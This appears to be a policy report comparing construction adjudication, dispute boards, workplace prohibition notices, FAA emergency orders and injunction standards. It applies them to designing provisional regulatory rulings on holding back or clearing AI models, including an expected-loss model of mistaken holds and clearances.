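In 2024 the housebuilder BDW used adjudication to claim £15 million from Ardmore, the contractor that had built its Crown Heights flats in Basingstoke by June 2004. BDW said the outer walls lacked fire barriers. Part of the claim was possible only because the Building Safety Act 2022 had retrospectively extended the time limit for claims about unfit homes from 6 years to 30. The adjudicator, John Riches, ordered Ardmore to pay £14.5 million. According to CMS, the court judgment that followed was the first to enforce an adjudicator's decision on fire defects under the Act.

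*BDW Trading Limited v Ardmore Construction Limited* (2024), a Technology and Construction Court judgment, shows that the 28-day procedure can take far longer than 28 days. Five more rounds of written argument followed Ardmore's response. Riches, the adjudicator, issued a 166-page decision 174 days after the referral. Ardmore refused to pay, and the court ruled 90 days after the decision, so BDW waited nearly nine months from the referral.

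Ardmore's main complaint was that it had found only five documents that might be relevant and had to rely on BDW's records. A removal firm had left some of Ardmore's archive boxes out in the rain in 2017, though nobody could tell whether any of them concerned this project. Ardmore argued that the process was bound to be unfair because an adjudicator has too little power to make an opponent search for documents.

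Mrs Justice Joanna Smith disagreed. Riches had ordered BDW to supply the four categories of document Ardmore asked for, and BDW had done so. Ardmore had not complained about gaps at the time. It had also ignored an invitation to inspect the walls before repairs began, and had not started investigating seriously until March 2024, 20 months after BDW's first letter. Smith accepted that courts should look harder at complaints of unfairness when the work is old, but she thought most of Ardmore's difficulties were its own fault.

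Riches never established which of two cladding systems was on the building. He found he did not need to, because both required fire barriers. Similarly, if an AI model's filter fails under both sides' accounts of how it works, a decision-maker short of time can rule without deciding which account is right.

In *Whyte and Mackay v Blyth & Blyth*, a Scottish case from 2013, Lord Malcolm refused to enforce an adjudicator's award of £3 million against a firm of engineers over a design. The award came more than six years after the building was finished, and much of the loss lay many years in the future. He refused partly because the adjudicator had failed to deal with certain issues. He also wrote that the adjudicator had faced "a next to impossible task", and that there was no urgency to justify such rough justice. In 2023 an English judge described it as the only reported case in which a court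 had clearly refused enforcement because of a claim's size and nature.

So British courts will nearly always enforce a decision in a complex case if the adjudicator believed they could decide it fairly. In *BDW*, reaching a fair decision took about three and a half times as long as the 49-day gap between a leading laboratory's releases.

### Poor decisions in large Australian cases

Australian adjudicators have less time. In New South Wales, whose 1999 law most other states copied, the party disputing a claim normally has five business days to answer the application, and the adjudicator then has ten to decide. These deadlines are reasonable for a plumber's monthly bill, but contractors can use the same procedure to claim tens of millions of dollars.

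*The Big Picture*, by Skaik, Coggins and Mills, reviews criticism that adjudicators' decisions in complex cases were not good enough. The causes it identifies include flawed appointments, lax rules about who may be an adjudicator, intimidation of adjudicators, and unclear limits on their authority. Because the paper studies existing criticism, it is useful as a list of what can go wrong but can't be used to estimate how often these problems occur.

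Skaik's interview study, *Operational problems and solutions of statutory complex adjudication*, has the same limitation. It reports the views of 23 practitioners in Australia and Singapore, who complained of short deadlines, biased nominating bodies, poorly regulated adjudicators and frequent challenges to jurisdiction. If they are right, giving the same adjudicator another fortnight would solve only part of the problem.

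Courts catch some of adjudicators' bad decisions. According to *Mandating the Continuing Professional Development in Statutory Adjudication* (2022), Australian judges have become more willing to intervene because of poor decision-making and adjudicators who ignored basic legal requirements. Queensland responded by making continuing training compulsory.

But judges in New South Wales can overturn an adjudicator's decision only for an error about jurisdiction. Mondaq's *Adjudicator discretion and legal error* describes a case in which an adjudicator wrongly thought he did not have to consider some of a builder's material, and so refused to decide a large part of its claim. Every appeal judge agreed that this was a mistake of law, but they still had to decide whether it was a kind they could correct.

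Under Western Australia's 2004 law, an adjudicator had to dismiss an application that was too complex to decide fairly in the time available. Mondaq's *Too complex to get it right* noted that a 2015 judgment gave clients more room to argue that a dispute was too complex. The rule avoids some bad decisions, but it also gives a party that wants delay a reason to make the dispute look complicated. An AI developer defending a released model could do that easily, since few people outside the company would know which complications mattered.

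### Queensland's longer track

Queensland introduced a separate timetable for large claims in 2014, in the same reforms that gave a public registrar the job of appointing adjudicators. The current version is in the Building Industry Fairness (Security of Payment) Act 2017.

| | Standard claim | Complex claim |
|---|---|---|
| Amount claimed | Up to A$750,000 | More than A$750,000 |
| Usual time to respond to the application | 10 business days | 15 business days, plus up to 15 more if the adjudicator agrees |
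| Time to decide after the response is due | 10 business days | 15 business days |
| Valid applications in 2024–25 | 273 | 51 |

A complex claim therefore takes about six weeks from application to decision, or nine if the respondent gets the longest extension for its response. A standard claim takes about four weeks. Unlike in Britain, the respondent can get more time without the other side's consent, which reduces the advantage of a claimant that has spent months preparing.

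The application numbers come from the state regulator's annual report, as summarised in Lawyers Weekly's *Adjudication is won on site not in the registry*. Adjudicators issued 214 decisions that year and awarded A$81.9 million of the A$956.9 million in dispute, less than 9%. One or two very large claims could account for most of the disputed money, so we can't infer from these totals that nine in ten claims failed. But adjudicators clearly did not just approve whatever large sums contractors claimed.

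According to the law firm Allens, a national review advised against separate tracks for complex and standard claims, and recommended instead letting a respondent ask for more time where appropriate. The Australian government had asked John Murray, a former head of the country's main builders' association, to find the best features of the various state laws. In *Review of Security of Payment Laws*, Murray (2017) made 86 recommendations and preferred the New South Wales model. Queensland's parliament had passed its new two-track law while he was finishing the report.

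Murray's approach fits the dispute better, because a claim's value doesn't determine its complexity. A claim for A$5 million may turn on whether somebody sent a notice on time, while one for A$200,000 may depend on contradictory soil tests. The argument for Queensland's approach is that nobody can dispute which side of A$750,000 a claim falls on, whereas a discretionary extension means the parties first argue about the timetable. An AI dispute would have no claimed sum, so the rules would need another simple test, such as whether anyone has to run new experiments on the model.

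### A second adjudicator in Singapore

In the doctoral thesis *Introducing review mechanisms into statutory construction adjudication*, Skaik (2017) argued that a review stage could improve decisions and keep courts and lawyers out of more disputes. Singapore already had a review stage under its *Building and Construction Industry Security of Payment Act 2004*, which provides for a "review adjudicator", or a panel of them, to reconsider the first decision.

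The first adjudication takes about 21 days, and the losing party must normally pay within a week, according to DLA Piper's *Adjudication in Singapore* (2025). A party told to pay at least S$100,000 more than it had offered has seven days to ask for a review. Since 2019, a claimant that gets much less than it asked for can also apply. The review normally takes 14 days. The adjudication and review can therefore be finished in about six weeks, the typical wait for a first decision in Britain.

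A party can't use the review to postpone payment. Singapore Mediation Centre's *Adjudication Review Application Form* (2025) requires it to pay the whole award into the centre's bank account when it applies. Its opponent can't spend the money or go bankrupt with it while the centre holds it, which solves the problem in *Bouygues*. An AI ruling has no equivalent, since a model is either available to a given user during the review or it isn't. The application fee is S$1,308, twice the fee for a first adjudication, and the reviewers also charge for their time.

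Requesting a review also carries a risk. The Singapore High Court has held that the reviewer considers the whole decision, including points the applicant did not challenge. The reviewer can therefore raise the award, lower it or leave it unchanged (Conventus Law, 2017). That should discourage parties from requesting a review just because it is available.

*CMC Ravenna Singapore Branch v CGW Construction & Engineering (S) Pte Ltd* (2017), a Singapore High Court case, concerned a new underground station. An adjudicator told CMC Ravenna to pay CGW S$340,515.61 plus tax. CMC Ravenna paid on 17 March 2017 and applied for a review. Its application was numbered as the first that year, so reviews were evidently uncommon. The review must have gone at least partly in its favour, because by 28 April it had the court's permission to enforce the result. The review did not keep the dispute out of court,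 because CGW then applied to have it set aside, objecting in part that a single reviewer had heard a case that needed a panel. It is unclear how often reviews change the adjudicator's decision.

The rule on panels is sensible. Legal Wires reports that three people must conduct the review if the award exceeds what the losing party had said it owed by at least S$1 million. Suppose each adjudicator gets 20% of cases wrong. If a second adjudicator of the same quality decides every case afresh, 20% of the results will still be wrong, though in different cases. But if three adjudicators vote and make their mistakes independently, the majority will be wrong in only about 10% of cases (3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³). Real panel members talk to each other and read the same documents, so the gain is smaller. Still, a single reviewer improves accuracy only if they know more than the first adjudicator, or if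 losing parties mostly request reviews of decisions that are wrong.

### Boards that recommend and boards that bind

A dispute board is one person or a panel, often of three, appointed by the parties to a project to deal with its disputes. A standing board starts work with the project and visits the site every few months, while an ad hoc board forms only when a dispute arises. Some boards issue recommendations, which either side may reject, and others issue binding decisions, which are provisional rulings.

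*The Effectiveness of Dispute Boards* (Glover, 2025) traces dispute boards to the Eisenhower Tunnel in Colorado. The state had paid out about US$50 million in claims on the first bore. For the second, in 1975, it appointed two engineers and a lawyer to make recommendations. They had no claims to consider for more than two years and eventually dealt with four minor ones, the largest for US$550,000. The board probably helped, but the state's experience of digging the first bore through the same mountain may also have reduced claims.

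California's transport department has better data on recommendations. Its boards dealt with 1,182 issues, finding for the contractor in 48%, for the department in 37%, and splitting the rest. The department accepted 57% of the recommendations that went against it, and contractors accepted 44% of theirs. Overall, the losing side accepted about half. Even so, after the department made boards compulsory on contracts over US$10 million, arbitration filings on its projects fell from 57 in 1998 to an average of 17 a year between 2013 and 2017. Apparently many parties that reject a recommendation don't think arbitration is worth it.

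Florida found in a 2002 audit that projects with dispute boards overran their schedules by 1.8% on average, compared with 19.1% for 60 projects without them. That gap is too large to credit to the boards alone. Florida didn't assign boards at random, and a manager who sets one up may well run the project better in other ways.

#### How many decisions go further

The largest set of individual decisions comes from a 2018 survey by the Dispute Resolution Board Foundation, which promotes dispute boards. The survey covered 231 projects worldwide, and on most of them the boards issued decisions rather than recommendations.

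| Outcome | Number | Share of all 512 decisions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Parties complied immediately | about 338 | 66% |
| Someone took the decision to arbitration | 32 | 6% |
| Arbitrators overturned it | 7 | 1.4% |

Glover, who was the foundation's president when he wrote the article, calls these figures "powerful evidence" that boards work. They are good evidence that boards end disputes. But like the 0.23% for British adjudicators, the 1.4% is a flawed measure of accuracy, because nobody checked the 480 decisions that never reached arbitrators. Arbitrators overturned 7 of the 32 that did, or 22%.

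King's College London's *2024 Dispute Boards International Survey* (Nazzini and Macedo Moreira, 2024) asked dispute board users about their experience from 2018 to 2023. It collected anonymous answers from 156 individuals, 34 companies, 18 institutions and 5 funders. The survey reports data on 4,019 boards, but the five funders reported almost half of them and did not answer the questions about compliance. Different respondents may also have reported the same board. Most of the findings on compliance come from about 120 individuals and 23 companies.

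Two-thirds of the individuals and 72% of the companies said that at most 10% of decisions went on to litigation or arbitration. 79% of individuals and 68% of companies said that when a dispute did go further, the later result was rarely or never substantially different. Both groups were answering from memory about their own cases, and many of the individuals presumably sit on boards.

The study's respondents also reported how often parties complied with each kind of finding. This table combines those who answered "always" and "most of the time".

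| | Recommendations | Binding decisions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Individuals | 66% | 70% |
| Companies | 43% | 52% |

Nazzini and Macedo Moreira conclude that compliance does not differ significantly between binding and non-binding decisions. If so, an expert panel with no power to bind a developer might achieve nearly as much as one with that power. But builders and their clients have to keep working together for years, and the losing side usually only has to pay money. A laboratory told to delay its best model would have much more reason to reject the advice, and might never need the evaluator's goodwill again.

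Standing boards are slower than adjudicators. The most common time from referral to finding was 76 to 90 days, which fits the 84 days allowed by the standard contracts of FIDIC, the international federation of consulting engineers. Respondents ranked the complexity of the case as the main influence on how long it took, and individual respondents ranked the availability of the board's members second. Knowing the project in advance evidently doesn't ensure a quick ruling if the board's three experts are too busy to write it promptly.

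Standing dispute boards are most useful before a formal dispute begins. Of the individuals who had seen a board try to head off disputes, 45% said a common result was that the dispute disappeared completely, but only 10% of the companies said this. A board usually costs no more than 0.5% of the project's total, but the project has to pay for regular visits even if nothing goes wrong.

A board member's long acquaintance with one side can also make the other side suspect bias. 83% of individuals had very rarely suspected the head of a board of bias, compared with 48% of companies. The usual reason for suspicion was the member's relationship with the other side. Experts who spent years inside an AI laboratory learning how its filters work would understand a dispute sooner than outsiders, but would have to work hard to convince a regulator that they were still neutral.

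### Persero and the problem of enforcement

Binding decisions have another weakness. Unless a country has a law on enforcing a board's decisions, the winner must go to arbitration or sue for breach of contract. Only 9% of individuals in the King's survey had ever taken part in such a case. The best-known example is the *Persero* litigation in Singapore, which involved PGN, Indonesia's state gas company.

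PGN had hired a contractor, CRW, to build a pipeline in Indonesia under a FIDIC contract. In November 2008 a dispute board ordered PGN to pay about US$17.3 million. PGN formally objected and didn't pay. The objection kept the decision from becoming final, but PGN still had to pay immediately.

CRW went to arbitration and asked only for an order to pay. The arbitrators gave it a final award in 2009 without considering whether the board's figure was correct. Singapore's courts set the award aside, and the Court of Appeal explained in 2011 that the contract did not let arbitrators turn a provisional decision into a final award without examining the merits.

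CRW had to start again. This time it asked the arbitrators to decide the whole dispute and to order PGN to pay in the meantime. They made that interim order in 2013. PGN challenged it too, but the Court of Appeal upheld it by two to one in May 2015. It had taken six and a half years to establish that the contract required PGN to pay promptly, and the arbitrators still had to decide how much PGN actually owed.

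Singapore's own 21-day adjudication law did not apply because the pipeline was in another country. FIDIC rewrote its contracts in 2017 so that a party can go straight to arbitration if the other side refuses to comply with a dispute board's decision, but the winner still needs an arbitrator's order before asking a court for enforcement. In *Macob*, where a statute backed the adjudicator and the court was willing to enforce the decision directly, the winner had its judgment in 37 days.

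## Safety orders that take effect at once: British workplaces and American aviation

If a construction adjudicator makes a mistake, the other side can usually repay the money. British safety inspectors and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can stop dangerous activities without first hearing from the employer or the pilot. An employment tribunal in Britain, or a judge of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) in the United States, can independently review the order afterwards. The available figures suggest that few orders are undone, but they are weak evidence of how many were mistaken.

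### The inspector's power

Under the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, an inspector can serve a prohibition notice if they think an activity involves a risk of serious personal injury. The notice must specify what creates the risk, and it bans the activity until someone fixes it. The inspector doesn't have to find a breach of the law, according to *Notices*, guidance from Britain's workplace regulator, the Health and Safety Executive. The European Commission needs both a danger and an apparent infringement before it can order an AI model off the market.

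Inspectors can make a notice take effect immediately or at a later date. HSE's *Types of notice* recommends a delay when stopping abruptly would create new dangers, for example in the middle of an industrial process. A regulator might want the same option for an AI model that security teams are using to repair software.

Disobeying a notice is a crime, and remains one even if a tribunal later cancels the notice, as both sides accepted in the UK Supreme Court's *HM Inspector of Health and Safety v Chevron North Sea Limited* (2018). *Prohibition and improvement notices*, an entry in Hansard, the record of Parliament, reports at least 20 prosecutions for breaching prohibition notices between 1975 and 1977, 19 of which ended in conviction. Inspectors served 8,114 such notices in those years, so either nearly everyone obeyed or inspectors seldom caught those who didn't.

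The recipient has 21 days to appeal to an employment tribunal, which can confirm, change or cancel the notice and may sit with expert assessors. Meanwhile the ban stands unless the tribunal agrees to suspend it, evidently because Parliament thought that the party causing a serious danger should have to wait for the outcome. Inspectors also serve improvement notices, which give an employer time to correct a breach of the law. An appeal suspends these automatically.

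### The Chevron case

In April 2013 an inspector and three specialist colleagues visited a Chevron installation in the North Sea. They thought the stairs and gratings leading to the helicopter deck were so corroded that someone might fall through. One of them tested a panel by hitting it with a fire axe. The inspector in charge then served a prohibition notice.

Chevron appealed in May, removed the metalwork in July and had it tested. The expert report, dated March 2014, found that all of it met the British Standard for strength except one panel. The inspector had damaged that panel with the axe, and it might well have passed otherwise.

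The tribunal would have upheld a modified notice if it had considered only what the inspector knew or should have known at the time. But it also considered the test results, found that there had been no risk of serious injury, and cancelled the notice. HSE's inspector appealed up to the Supreme Court, relying on a 2015 judgment of the Court of Appeal in England, which held that a tribunal should ask only whether the facts available to the inspector justified the notice.

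Lady Black, writing for a unanimous UK Supreme Court, sided with Chevron. An employer appeals against the notice, not the inspector's opinion, so the tribunal must decide whether the danger existed on the day of the notice. It can use any evidence that helps, including later tests. Lady Black also noted that an inspector has no power to withdraw an immediate notice, even when convinced it was a mistake. If tribunals ignored new evidence, an employer could be prosecuted for doing something safe or have to make pointless repairs before restarting.

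The inspector objected that allowing new evidence would make appeals slower and more expensive. Lady Black replied that an employer under a ban has every reason to hurry. She also thought that inspectors, who often decide "without the luxury of comprehensive information", might feel freer to act if an appeal could correct their mistakes. That seems right about inspectors, but correction was slow for Chevron, which won at the tribunal in 2014, according to vLex's *HM Inspector Of Health And Safety (Appellant) v Chevron North Sea Limited*, and then faced legal argument until February 2018.

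An employer can't use the *Chevron* rule to rely on later repairs, because the tribunal assesses the risk as it was on the day of the notice. If the same rule applied to AI, a developer could submit new tests of the version the regulator had stopped, but not tests of an improved version. The developer would therefore need to keep a working copy of the stopped version, including its filters.

### Notices and appeals in numbers

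HSE issued about 1,200 prohibition notices in 2024–25, down from about 1,800 the year before, according to the law firm DAC Beachcroft. The figures for appeals, from Hansard (1984), are much older. They cover 1975 to 1982 and don't separate prohibition notices from improvement notices.

| 1975–82 | Total |
|---|---:|
| Prohibition notices | 24,814 |
| Improvement notices | 85,226 |
| Appeals against either kind | 868 |
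| Successful appeals | 47 |

Employers appealed against fewer than 1% of notices and won about 5% of those appeals. They withdrew most of the appeals they brought in 1976 and 1977, so they must have won a larger share of those that a tribunal decided.

There is about one successful appeal for every 2,300 notices, but like the 0.23% for British adjudicators, this isn't an error rate. Employers may accept a mistaken notice because mending a staircase is often cheaper than proving that it was safe. These appeals also predate *Chevron*, and Gunnyeon (2018) wrote in *HSE appeals* that notices had until recently been hard to overturn even when a company could show there had been no risk. Reputation also affects who appeals. HSE's side told the Supreme Court that employers very commonly appeal to keep a notice off the public register, so a firm that doesn't bid for large contracts has less reason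 to appeal.

The figures also leave out cases where an inspector wrongly decides that a staircase, for example, is safe, because there is then no notice to appeal against.

### Emergency orders in American aviation

Pilots, mechanics, airlines and repair stations in the United States need certificates from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). When the FAA suspends or revokes one, the holder can appeal to a separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board. An appeal normally puts the order on hold. But under *49 USC 44709*, the order takes effect at once if the FAA tells the Board that there is an emergency and that safety requires it.

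Before 2000 the Board had no power to review that claim. Congress gave it that power after the FAA grounded Bob Hoover, a well-known airshow pilot. AVweb's *The “Hoover Dam”* recounts that FAA inspectors watched him perform in 1992 and reported two months later that his flying was badly flawed and he looked frail. The doctors who examined him found him fit, but the FAA grounded him in April 1993 with support from two doctors who had not examined him.

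The review now has two stages. The first concerns only whether there is an emergency, and the second covers the whole case. The deadlines below come from the statute and from the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations.

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Holder asks for a review of the emergency | 2 days after receiving the order |
| FAA replies | 2 days after receiving the request |
| Judge rules on the emergency | 5 days after the request |
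| Holder appeals against the order itself | 10 days after the FAA serves it |
| Judge holds a full hearing | 30 days after the appeal |
| Either side appeals to the Board | 2 days after the judge's decision |
| Board makes its final decision | 60 days after the holder's appeal |

The judge makes the first ruling on written submissions, and neither side can appeal it. If the judge finds no emergency, the holder can go back to work while the case continues. If the judge upholds the emergency, the holder stays grounded, possibly even after winning the full hearing, because an FAA appeal to the Board suspends the judge's decision.

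The judges can meet these deadlines only if they are at work. When government funding lapsed on 1 October 2025, the NTSB furloughed all of them. The NTSB's *Notice of Unavailability* (2025) told parties that the judges could not hold hearings or issue decisions, even in emergency cases. An order already in force would presumably have stayed in force.

### What the judge has to assume

In the first stage, the judge must assume that the FAA's factual allegations are true. The judge then decides whether, on those facts, letting the certificate holder keep working during the appeal would probably compromise safety. A pilot who denies the allegations must wait until the second stage to dispute them.

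AVweb followed the first 24 requests for review, up to October 2000. The chief judge, William Fowler, rejected six for procedural faults, such as a missing copy of the order, and the other 18 on their substance. One came from a pilot named Esser, whom the FAA accused of making 13 commercial flights in January 1999 after his medical certificate had expired. The FAA revoked his pilot's certificate about 17 months later, when his medical certificate was valid again. Esser asked how much of an emergency there could be after so long. Fowler answered that "emergency" can describe a serious situation as well as an urgent one.

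Another case concerned Baird, an airline dispatcher whose college had incomplete records of her training. When she heard about the FAA's audit in March 2000, she sent it certified details of the missing instruction. The FAA did not reply, and in August it suspended her certificate by emergency order. Fowler called the silence "quite dismaying", but he had to accept the FAA's allegation that nobody could prove she was qualified. When the article's author later asked him what could ever justify a stay, Fowler said it "would be hard to think of any".

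The test has since become less strict. At first judges asked only whether the FAA had abused its discretion. Since 2003 they have asked whether the emergency finding was appropriate. Since 2012 they have had to accept relevant evidence on that point, but they must still assume that the allegations are true. By 2012 at least one request had succeeded, in a case about a refused drug test.

NTSB's *Rules of Practice in Air Safety Proceedings* (2012) records that pilots' groups and much of the industry wanted the Board to drop that assumption. An association of repair stations said the assumption "effectively swallows the rule" by making the review meaningless. A transport workers' union proposed requiring the FAA to show a substantial likelihood of winning, as a party seeking a preliminary injunction must.

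The Board replied that it had four judges for the whole country and couldn't arrange a hearing and write a reasoned decision in five days. Telephone hearings would be quicker, but judges would find it harder to tell who was being truthful. The Board also thought its review was already similar to the injunction test.

The shortage of time is a good reason not to hear witnesses, but a weaker reason to assume one side's facts are true, since a judge could read documents like Baird's in an afternoon and give them some weight. The comparison with injunctions is also unconvincing, because a judge who assumes the allegations are true can't weigh how strong the FAA's evidence is. A five-day review on the FAA model would have been little help to Anthropic in June 2026, when much of the dispute was about what the jailbreak could do.

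### What happened to the orders

The best figures on outcomes predate the two-stage review. *Aviation Safety* (1998), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, covers 3,742 emergency orders in cases the FAA closed in fiscal years 1990 to 1997. More than three-quarters ended with a suspended or revoked certificate. In fewer than 5%, the FAA dropped the case because it found no violation or too little evidence. The rest ended in other ways, such as a fine or the certificate's expiry.

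An earlier report, GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1991), looked at 52 emergency revocations against air taxi and commuter operators between January 1987 and May 1991. Five of them, about 10%, were later overturned or reduced to a lesser penalty.

These rates are far higher than the one in 2,300 for British notices, but that doesn't mean the FAA made more mistakes. A pilot who loses a career has much more reason to contest the order than an employer who has to replace a grating. The 5% also depends partly on the FAA's own judgement of its evidence.

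Other findings in the 1998 report cast doubt on how urgent the orders were. In half the cases the FAA took more than about four months to issue the order after learning of the violation, and in some it took over two years. The holder could keep flying or repairing aircraft in the meantime. In 1990 the FAA had also decided to generally revoke a certificate immediately when the holder had shown a lack of qualification. Emergency revocations rose from 184 that year to between 264 and 382 a year afterwards. Practice also varied by region. In the Southwest, 38% of certificate actions began with an emergency order, compared with 14% in the South.

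The FAA said that some investigations are complex or require extensive checks of records. That is fair, and a slow investigation is no reason to let a mechanic keep working once the FAA has established that the mechanic is unqualified. But an agency that has spent four months investigating could usually take a few more days to hear the other side before it acts. In *Acting unethically?*, AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, was still complaining in December 2024 that the FAA lets investigations drag on and then seeks emergency revocation to get round a rule against stale complaints.

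### Who pays for a wrong stop

In both countries these orders protect the public, but the person or company stopped bears most of the losses. A British employer may lose production, reputation and the chance to bid for contracts, and an American pilot may lose their income. AVweb quotes a senator's account of an American Airlines captain who faced revocation in 1996, partly over records from 1979. His employer gave him a desk job while the case went on, which a self-employed pilot could not have counted on.

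Winning an appeal doesn't make up for these losses. A British tribunal can cancel the notice, but the 1974 Act's appeal section gives it no power to award compensation for lost business. The employer can ask for its legal costs, according to HSE's *Notice of appeal*. In the United States, a holder who defeats the FAA can apply for legal fees under the Equal Access to Justice Act, up to a maximum hourly rate. The FAA may still have to pay if it withdraws its complaint. In 2012 a federal appeals court held that a company counted as the winner when seeking fees because the judge had dismissed the FAA's complaint for good. The fees don't replace lost wages, and in 2012 the NTSB declined to consider extending them to work done before the appeal.

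If agencies had to pay for every wrong stop, they would have a reason to check their evidence sooner, but they might also hesitate in a real emergency. Requiring payment only when the agency had ignored evidence it already held, as in Baird's case, would reduce that risk, though the parties would then argue about what the agency knew.

The two systems differ more over late evidence. A British tribunal has no fixed deadline for its decision, so Chevron could wait 11 months for its strength tests and still use them. An American holder can bring any relevant evidence to the full hearing, but the hearing normally takes place within 30 days of the appeal. After the Board's final decision, the holder has another 30 days to ask it to reconsider, and must explain why any new evidence could not have been found earlier. Tests that took as long as Chevron's would arrive months too late. The holder can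 give up the fast timetable to gain time, but will then be grounded for longer unless the order is stayed.

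## Which way a provisional ruling should lean when errors cannot be undone

A decision-maker who has only a few weeks will sometimes be wrong about whether an AI model is safe, so it matters which mistakes are reversible. For a model with open weights, the ruling should usually lean towards waiting, because nobody can recall the weights once people have downloaded them. For a model on the developer's own servers, the answer depends on how much harm it could do before the developer switches it off and how much its users would lose without it.

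### What a later decision can restore

| What is at stake | Can a later decision restore it? |
|---|---|
| A disputed payment | Yes, usually with interest, unless the recipient is insolvent |
| Sales lost during a hold | Only if someone has to compensate the developer, and the amount is hard to estimate |
| A lead over rivals | No |
| Defenders' access to a useful model | It can restore the access, but cannot undo attacks that happened in the meantime |
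| Harm to third parties | Money can make up for some thefts, but not for deaths or leaked secrets |
| Published weights | No |

An adjudicator's mistake about money can usually be reversed, whichever side it favored, but in an AI dispute, wrongly clearing a model and wrongly holding it back can both do permanent damage. Anthropic could not get back the 18 days that Fable 5 was unavailable, and if the model had helped someone break into a hospital's network, no later ruling could have undone that.

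The developer's loss from a false hold is roughly limited to what the model would have earned before its successor replaced it. The harm from a false clearance has no similar limit, especially if the developer has published the weights.

A hold may also harm users less than it seems to. Anthropic told customers in June that all its other models would stay available, so customers lost only the difference between Fable and their next-best option. Attackers who jailbreak Fable likewise gain only what it offers beyond their own next-best option.

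### How American judges weigh the two mistakes

A judge who considers a preliminary injunction has a similar problem, because one side will suffer until trial and it may turn out to be the side that was right. The law professor John Leubsdorf argued in 1978 that the judge should choose whichever course is expected to cause less irreparable harm to someone's legal rights. Posner (1986), in *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, an appeals court judgment, turned this into a formula. The judge should grant the injunction only if

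P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd

where P is the chance that the plaintiff will win at trial, Hp is the irreparable harm to the plaintiff without an injunction, and Hd is the irreparable harm to the defendant with one. The left side is the expected cost of wrongly refusing, and the right side is the expected cost of wrongly granting. Suppose a plaintiff has a 40% chance of winning and would lose $3 million without an injunction, while the defendant would lose $1 million with one. The judge should grant it, because $1.2 million is more than $0.6 million, even though the plaintiff will probably lose the case.

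In *American Hospital Supply*, Hospital Products, which made surgical staplers, tried to drop its American distributor, and a judge ordered it to keep the distributor until trial. The distributor had $10 million to $30 million of unsold staplers, depending on the estimate. Its potential loss was irreparable mainly because Hospital Products was nearly insolvent and might never pay damages. The distributor was rich and had posted a $5 million bond to compensate Hospital Products if the injunction proved to be a mistake. Posner therefore upheld the order.

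Hospital Products filed for bankruptcy two months after the injunction. Judge Swygert, who dissented, thought the injunction might have helped destroy a company whose value no bond could measure. A provisional ruling against deployment could do the same to a small AI developer with only one good model.

Posner's formula also allows for harm to outsiders, which the judge adds to Hp or Hd. This is essential for AI because most people at risk from an unsafe model would not be parties to the dispute.

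*Preliminary Injunctions* (Leubsdorf, 2007) defends this approach against a proposal to give an injunction to any plaintiff who has some claim and posts a bond for the defendant's losses. Bonds would work even less well for AI. A developer could post a bond to cover stolen money but not the harm from a bioweapon, and an outside evaluator could not afford one that covered a leading laboratory's lost sales.

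#### Two criticisms of the formula

Brooks (2023) acknowledges that almost no academics criticize the formula, but thinks it lets judges replace the law with their own views on policy. After a trial, a judge who finds that a casino is legal can't close it for being a bad idea, so Brooks sees no reason to allow that before the trial. He proposes that judges decide the merits but also consider how easily they could change course after each option. For example, a judge who would narrowly allow an execution today, but sees a 40% chance of changing her mind, should delay it.

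Brooks's criticism matters most where a law already sets how much risk is acceptable. The decision-maker should then apply that standard rather than invent one. If no such law exists, the decision-maker has to weigh the harms, and it is better to do so openly.

Bray (2026), in *Preliminary Injunctions on a Blank Slate*, doubts that judges can predict the merits well so early in a case. He thinks the main purpose of a preliminary injunction is to stop a party from doing something, such as revealing a trade secret, that would leave the court with no useful remedy. To decide whether to grant one, the judge mostly needs to know which harms are irreparable. Bray adds that a judge can limit an order to a week or a month and reconsider it as evidence arrives. He warns against trying to prevent all harm in the meantime.

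A provisional ruling on an AI model would decide the merits early, so it would be prone to the errors that worry Bray. That is a good reason to estimate how much harm those errors would do.

### The expected loss from a fast ruling

Let p be the chance that a model is unsafe. H is the harm if the developer deploys an unsafe model until the final decision, and D is the cost of withholding a safe one for the same period. Both include only losses that nobody can make good later. The decision-maker wrongly clears a share a of unsafe models and wrongly holds a share b of safe ones. The expected losses are:

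- **Always deploy:** pH
- **Always hold:** (1 − p)D
- **Fast ruling:** paH + (1 − p)bD

Suppose that p = 0.05, D = 100 and a = b = 0.2. These numbers are only illustrative, and nobody has measured the error rate of fast rulings, even in construction.

| H | Always deploy | Always hold | Fast ruling |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 200 | 10 | 95 | 21 |
| 475 | 24 | 95 | 24 |
| 1,900 | 95 | 95 | 38 |
| 7,600 | 380 | 95 | 95 |
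| 20,000 | 1,000 | 95 | 219 |

The fast ruling leads to a smaller loss than either fixed rule only when H is between 475 and 7,600, or about 5 to 76 times D. It helps most when H is 1,900, where the two fixed rules lead to equal losses and the fast ruling cuts that loss by 60%.

To see where these limits come from, suppose 50 of 1,000 models are unsafe. The decision-maker holds 40 unsafe models and 190 safe ones, and clears the other 10 unsafe models and 760 safe ones. The holds are worthwhile only if the harm from the 40 unsafe models would exceed the loss from withholding the 190 safe ones, so 40H must be more than 190 × 100, or H more than 475. The clearances are worthwhile only if 10H is less than 760 × 100, or H less than 7,600.

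In this example, 83% of the holds are mistakes, even when the procedure works better than either fixed rule. Developers would complain about most holds and usually be right. The share of mistaken holds would probably be lower in practice, because people would mainly dispute the riskier models. If p were 0.2, half the holds would be correct, and the useful range for H would be 100 to 1,600.

#### Leaning towards one error

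The decision-maker can also choose which error to risk more. Someone who demands strong proof of safety will clear fewer unsafe models but hold back more safe ones. The next table compares three decision-makers, with p and D as before.

| Decision-maker | a | b | Expected loss if H = 500 | Expected loss if H = 5,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Leans towards clearing | 0.40 | 0.05 | 15 | 105 |
| Leans neither way | 0.20 | 0.20 | 24 | 69 |
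| Leans towards holding | 0.05 | 0.40 | 39 | 51 |

Which way a provisional ruling should lean depends on the harm at stake, so a panel should not use one standard of proof for every dispute. It should require less proof of safety for a model that might help with petty fraud than for one that might help someone attack a power grid.

### Accuracy, time and staged access

If the decision-maker halved both error rates to 0.1, the ruling would have a lower expected loss than either fixed rule for any H between about 211 and 17,100. At error rates of 0.5, the decision-maker would do no better than chance, and no value of H would give the ruling a lower expected loss than both fixed rules.

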